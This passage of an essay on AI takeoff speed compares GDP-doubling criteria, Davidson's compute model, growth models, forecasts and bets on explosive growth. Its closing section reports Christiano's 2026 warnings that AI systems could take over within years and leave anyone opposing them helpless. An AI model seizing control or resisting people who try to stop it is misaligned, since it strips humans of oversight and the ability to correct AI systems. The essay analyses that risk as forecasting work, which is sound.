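GDP still has advantages over the alternatives. Governments publish it, and it draws on the spending and income of millions of firms and households. An AI company can exaggerate or conceal what its systems do, but it can't easily fake a doubling of world output. People applying Kokotajlo's conditions in good faith would disagree about whether the world had become strange enough to meet them.

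GDP also covers every paid use of AI, including uses that no test designer thought of, and weights each by what people pay for it. It has some bearing on power too, since a country whose economy doubles in four years can afford far more computers, factories and weapons than a rival whose economy stands still. The connection is loose, as the $10,000-an-hour AGI illustrates, but by the time world output has doubled in four years, people will certainly have noticed a change.

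GDP is a good way to settle afterwards what kind of takeoff occurred. It is much worse as a warning, because the figures come out after the event and AI may have improved a great deal before growth speeds up.

### Davidson's measure

Davidson considered defining takeoff as the time for GDP growth to rise from 5% to 30% a year. He liked that this was easy to measure but worried that AI's abilities might explode with little or delayed effect on GDP. His Open Philanthropy report instead sets two milestones: AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Takeoff is the time between the two, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organizations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritized it. There must also be enough computing power to replace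 everyone doing the tasks. At the first milestone, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, whether or not anyone deploys it.

The estimate proceeds in four steps.

1. *How far is it from 20% to 100%?* Davidson measures the distance in "effective compute", which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much as 20% automation, with anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.
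2. *How fast would people cover that distance without AI's help?* Effective compute grows through better algorithms, cheaper computation and bigger budgets. A simple calculation has it roughly tripling every year, which covers a factor of 10,000 in about eight years.
3. *How much does AI help?* A fuller model of investment lengthens the eight years to about twelve. Davidson then lets AI take over a growing share of research on software and chips, and of the economy that pays for them. This cuts the time to about five years.
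4. *What if the inputs are wrong?* He ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs. The median takeoff lasted about three years, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work.

After adjusting for things the model left out, Davidson in 2023 gave a 10% probability to a takeoff of under about four months, 50% to under three years and 90% to under twenty. He described these probabilities as "massively in flux". The first step is the least certain, because comparisons of brain size suggested a gap of around a hundredfold, while the improvement from the language model GPT-2 to its successor GPT-3 suggested around 100,000-fold.

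In the simulations, the median doubling time of world output fell from 21.1 years a decade before full automation to 8.4 years with five years left, 2.4 with two years left and 0.7 with one year left. If these figures are joined into a single path, which Davidson didn't do, output rises by roughly 75% to 85% in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts, a little short of the 100% that Christiano's test requires. Each median comes from a separate ranking of the simulations, so no single run necessarily follows this path. Davidson also warned that the model's growth rates were too high because it ignores delays in deployment.

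Davidson's measure captures AI's abilities before they reach the economy, which was Kokotajlo's main demand, but nobody can look up its value. Davidson admits that the share of tasks AI can perform will be hard to measure, and that the economy has no fixed list of tasks because new ones keep appearing.

### Growth models since 2025

The research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a model in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and automation raises output that pays for more investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that with the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year between 50% and 70% automation. The defaults also gave 23% growth in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely. When they added investor uncertainty, barriers to workers changing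 jobs and a tendency to underinvest in research, growth at 40% automation was 12%.

At 20% growth, output doubles in just under four years. The default economy would therefore pass Christiano's test if automation took at least four years to climb from 30% of tasks to the level at which a one-year doubling began. With the added obstacles, the four-year doubling would require more automation. But GATE is poorly suited to testing Kokotajlo's worry because it ties AI research to GDP from the start. Potlogea and Ho explain that software in the model can't improve by several factors of ten in a year unless the whole economy grows at rates like 1,000%.

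In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) distinguish two feedback loops: advances in each field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other fields produced a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

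If output followed the hyperbolic formula from today's growth rate, six years would be too short to pass Christiano's test. Growth on that curve equals *k* divided by the years remaining, so 3% growth with six years left gives *k* = 0.18, below the 1/2 that the strict reading requires. A path that starts at 3% growth needs about 17 years to pass. Davidson and colleagues' economy need not follow this curve, and if growth jumped early, when automation begins, the takeoff could still count as slow.

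Other models produce no such explosion, at least within the periods or conditions they consider. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, describe an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. At that rate, output would double in about five years, which is still slower than a four-year doubling. The research institute RAND compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely, and found that growth was 3.8 percentage points a year higher on average in the second. If growth in the first world were 3%, output in the second would double roughly every ten years.

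Much of this spread comes from assumptions about investment and bottlenecks. In a technical note from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the growth rate of an economy run by machines equals the share of output reinvested, times the yearly output per dollar of machines, minus depreciation. If a dollar of machines produces 50 cents a year and loses 10% of its value, output doubles in four years only if people reinvest about 58% of it. At roughly today's investment rate of 25%, the same economy would grow by only 2.5% a year. Full automation therefore allows very fast growth only if people give up a lot of consumption or build much more productive machines.

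### Watching research, and the trouble with "slow"

AI research may run far ahead of GDP, so an alternative is to measure how much AI speeds up research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a useful threshold, "self-sustaining acceleration", which it defines as the stage when AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. Ordinary feedback loops, which AI has had for a long time, don't meet this threshold.

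Such a measure would give earlier warning than GDP, but the evidence is held by a few companies with reasons to keep it secret. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes visibility into the automation of AI research its first priority. Faster research also does not translate directly into faster progress. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that real research speeds up only if people can divide it into useful tasks and work on them at the same time. Epoch AI still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but finds the usual evidence for it weaker than it had seemed.

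Having several measures makes the word "slow" even more awkward. In a conclusion framed as a reply to Christiano, Davidson's report says that progress can be continuous and still take AI from 20% to 100% of tasks in under a year. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes replacing slow and fast with "smooth" and "sharp", or with "soft" and "hard", and warns that the old words could lead policy-makers to confuse a smooth takeoff with a distant one.

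A commenter objected that calling a takeoff smooth doesn't specify how long it lasts. If superintelligence needs only about three times the computation of the first economically transformative AI, developers scaling steadily could get from that AI to superintelligence in a year. The commenter cared more about how long it would take to get from AI that triples the research workforce's output to AI that makes the best human scientists obsolete. Another participant proposed replacing the adjectives with the expected unit of time, as in a "months-long takeoff" or a "years-long takeoff".

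## Bets and forecasts, and how they stand in 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted a bet on the record, and world output was the obvious subject, but only Christiano could easily collect. If output doubled over four fairly normal years, everyone would see that he had been right, but Yudkowsky's forecast would come true only as the world ended. In the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript, Christiano said, "you don't get to win until doom". He suggested betting on a single year of 10% world growth before then, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look to him like the start of Christiano's scenario.

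Christiano made a fuller offer in the comments on his post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave a 25% chance that real growth would exceed 10% in each of four consecutive years before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible, and the growth would have to feel like the result of automation. Yudkowsky would win early if it became clear that there was no time left for four such years, for instance if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that these conditions were rather arbitrary and that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. Moving the deadline back would only make Yudkowsky's position worse.

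The offer also sets a lower growth threshold than the criterion. Four years of 10% annual growth would raise output by 46%, whereas doubling it in four years takes nearly 19% a year. Christiano was willing to consider a higher threshold, but said his probability would then start to fall.

### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano did settle on a question with a firm deadline, but it was about mathematics rather than growth. In November 2021 Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if, in 2024, an AI met the IMO Grand Challenge, which requires an AI that can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the probability of that at about 1%, and of gold by the end of 2025 at under 4%. He then looked through ten past papers and considered how a very impressive theorem prover would do. Two papers looked possible, four looked tough but possible, and four looked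 out of reach. In some years four correct answers out of six are enough for gold, so a machine with several attempts might get an easy paper.

Christiano therefore raised his figure for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem, which he considered a purer test. When someone told Yudkowsky that forecasters gave the challenge about 8% by 2025, he doubled that to "at least 16%".

The bet covered the contests of 2022 to 2025. An AI built before the contest had to reach gold under the challenge's time limits, though its makers didn't have to publish it. "Hardest problem" usually meant problem 6, but it meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Silver or bronze would not count as a win for Yudkowsky, and Christiano thought those results much more likely, at perhaps 20%. They staked their reputations as forecasters rather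 than money.

In 2024 Google's AlphaProof system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. It solved problem 6, but that was an algebra problem and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule treated problem 3 as the hardest, and that was still unsolved. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced experimental language models that had each solved every problem except problem 6, just enough for gold. A public prediction market on the gold question resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post noted that he had confirmed the result. Christiano lost on gold, but the AI systems had not solved the hardest problem, an outcome he had given a 4% chance of happening.

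They scored the bet in bits, by comparing the probabilities that each had given to what actually happened:

- Gold: log2(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky.
- No gold: log2(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano.

Christiano had encouraged Yudkowsky to state a higher probability if he wanted more credit for a win. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits if there was a gold and lost 0.44 bits if there wasn't.

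Taken literally, one bit of evidence means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A reader who would have shifted by about 5% objected that this was far too much. Christiano largely agreed, because the bet compared a few hours of thought about olympiad problems rather than two complete views of AI.

He had also written down how losing the bet would change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and that of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. An AI gold would suggest to him that engineering effort and social facts limit takeoff more than slow, smooth scaling does. But he said he would change his forecasts less if AI won gold in only some of the four years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own rule his probability of a hard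 takeoff should have ended up between 30% and 50%.

That is a big update from a bet that Christiano considered weak evidence about the deeper disagreement. He called it mostly a brute test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving didn't have much of a trend to break. It had also attracted little investment and had little economic value, so a jump there would not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields.

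This defence was weaker by 2025 than in 2022, because the winning systems were general language models from two of the best-funded AI companies, not the work of a neglected specialty. But strong mathematical ability in general models is roughly what one would expect from Christiano's remark that AI techniques are "all the same stuff."

The route to gold also looks fairly gradual. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from 5 for an easy problem to 50 for a "brutal" one. Chen rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, had solved the hardest of the five when given several attempts. Epoch AI concluded that the real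 advance was in reliability, because the new models produced five complete proofs with a single submission for each. Yudkowsky was closer about the date, but the result gives little support to his claim that abilities arrive in sudden jumps.

### Three looser predictions

Christiano made other predictions in 2021 that nobody turned into bets. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would start below $10 million a year and then double annually, which would put it below $320 million after five years. Coding assistants have grown much faster. Anthropic said that Claude Code alone reached annualized revenue of $1 billion in November 2025, six months after its public release. Yudkowsky deserves little credit here, because he had said he would have no right to be very surprised whether Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

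Investment has moved toward what Christiano predicted. He expected Google alone to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and the industry eventually to spend trillions. Yudkowsky said that sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centers. Most of this went to buildings and chips, so it doesn't yet match what Christiano described, but it far exceeds the $10 billion a year he had estimated for AI research in 2021.

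Christiano did worst on Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. He expected buyers to move away from its processors eventually and said the company "can't maintain that markup". Its gross margin instead rose from about 62% in the financial year ending in January 2021 to 75% in the year ending in January 2025. His prediction had no deadline, as Yudkowsky pointed out when he asked what period it covered. Still, Nvidia's case went against Christiano's general view that competition quickly erodes a lead once the prize is large.

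### Probabilities for the criterion

In the discussions of late 2021, Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own test. He gave 10% to 20% to the wilder kind of world that Yudkowsky expects. The remaining 70% covers both slow takeoff and futures in which output never doubles in a year. He thought those futures, in which there is no singularity or a single dominant power halts growth before it gets that fast, were about as likely as Yudkowsky's scenario.

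Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% on an intuitive definition, and at about 85% if it was defined by doublings of world output. Bensinger thought Yudkowsky would say the chance of a four-year doubling coming first was far below 30%. Another participant guessed 5% for a soft takeoff, 80% for a hard one and 15% for something else.

The forecasting site Metaculus has hosted a question on Christiano's criterion since 2018, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles*. Its 221 forecasters gave a probability of 57% in April 2025, with a range of 40% to 65%, and 57% again that October. A matching question, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), stood at 61%. The two figures should be close, because a smooth hyperbolic path that passes either test also passes the other.

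The 57% is harder to reconcile with another Metaculus question. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), by the user WilliamKiely, covers any four-year doubling before 2050, whether takeoff is fast or slow. Its forecast was 43% in October 2025, up from 34% in December 2024. Both questions are due to resolve in 2050, and the probability that a four-year doubling comes before any one-year doubling can't exceed the probability that a four-year doubling happens at all.

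The figures are consistent if forecasters on the criterion ignored futures in which output never doubles that quickly. In that case, the chance of either kind of takeoff by 2050 is 43%, and 57% of that goes to a slow one. This gives about 25% for a slow takeoff, 18% for a fast one and 57% for neither. The comparison is rough because 222 people had answered one question and 92 the other. Forecasters also have little reason to account for Yudkowsky's scenario, because nobody would be left to award the points.

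Metaculus forecasters also seem to expect very fast growth to follow AGI, whereas Christiano expected it before AGI. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) gave a 58% chance of a year of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI. A related forecast on the same page put the first year of 25% growth about 3.4 years after AGI, with a range from a year and a half before AGI to almost 14 years after it.

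### Money on explosive growth

Some people have bet money on growth, though not on the order of the doublings. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan and Matthew Barnett bet on whether world output would exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by the start of 2043. If it does, Caplan will pay Barnett whatever $2,000 of S&P 500 index shares bought in July 2023 have become worth. Otherwise, Barnett will pay Caplan the same for $500 of shares. They used shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett were right.

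A much larger bet followed in August 2026, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, staked $10,000 on explosive growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The fast-growth side is risking $60,000 to win $240,000, so it breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20%.

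That side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Comparing with the previous peak prevents a rebound from a recession from counting, a problem that had also worried Yudkowsky and Christiano. The bet counts only human beings as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. The stakes rise with consumer prices. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the money to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

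Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the bet as a genuine and important disagreement and sides with Moll. The fast-growth side is probably more confident than the odds imply. The payout is adjusted for inflation, but $40,000 would matter less to people living through explosive growth than it does now, so anyone taking that side should want a chance of winning comfortably above 20%.

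The bet can't settle Christiano's argument with Yudkowsky. It concerns American growth rather than world output, and growth of 15% a year is too slow to double output in four years. More importantly, a 15% year could occur in either a slow or a fast takeoff. If Yudkowsky is right that growth will look ordinary until the end, Moll's side would be ahead until everyone was dead, and the bet would never be paid.

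### Kokotajlo's date test

In 2021, Kokotajlo used the criterion to argue that a slow takeoff and AGI within ten years were hard to believe together. If AGI arrives in 2030, he argued, Christiano's view implies that world output doubles over 2025 to 2028 and again during 2029. Growth should therefore have been about to accelerate when he was writing, and he saw no sign of it. Kokotajlo said Christiano agreed, but that Christiano and Ajeya Cotra mostly responded by doubting that AGI would come so early, while he mostly doubted that takeoff would be slow.

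The table applies the same test as of December 2026, assuming that world output has grown by 3% a year until then. The last column shows the growth needed to complete a four-year doubling just before the first one-year doubling starts.

| One-year doubling starts | Four-year doubling covers | Yearly growth needed from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 2024–2027 | 83%, for one year |
| January 2029 | 2025–2028 | 37%, for two years |
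| January 2030 | 2026–2029 | 25%, for three years |
| January 2031 | 2027–2030 | 19%, for four years |

Official US figures so far show growth well short of a four-year doubling. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, which Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Business investment in AI and consumer spending drove the upward revision. At that rate, an economy doubles in about sixteen years. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), which is at the low end of the range for annual growth over the past two years. So some of the economy's growth comes from building data centers, and AI has not yet made the average hour of work much more productive.

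In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

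In 2021 Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of research across the whole field, then doubling it again in six months and again in three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to one year. METR's finding is narrower, since it covers one company and one type of task. But if AI research did speed up as Christiano imagined, there would be very little time for world output to complete a four-year doubling before a one-year doubling.

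### Christiano's warnings in November 2026

Christiano's own forecasts have become much more urgent. Field reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), for Forbes Australia, that Christiano told an audience in Toronto he saw a high risk of AI taking over within three years. According to Wells in *Driverless* (2026), he meant that AI systems would be in control and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one individual facing the US military.

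A few days later he gave shorter-term numbers in an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers press ahead without precautions. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. According to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026), his reasons included a finding by METR and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take at least months.

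These probabilities concern superintelligence and control rather than growth, but they are hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output began a one-year doubling soon afterwards, the table's first row would apply, and world output would have to grow by about 83% in 2027 for a four-year doubling to come first. The criterion could still hold if factories, power plants and regulators delayed the effect on output for several years. The four-year doubling would then come after superintelligence and give none of the advance warning that Christiano hoped for in 2018. Patel also raised the gap between research and the economy, asking why AI revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.
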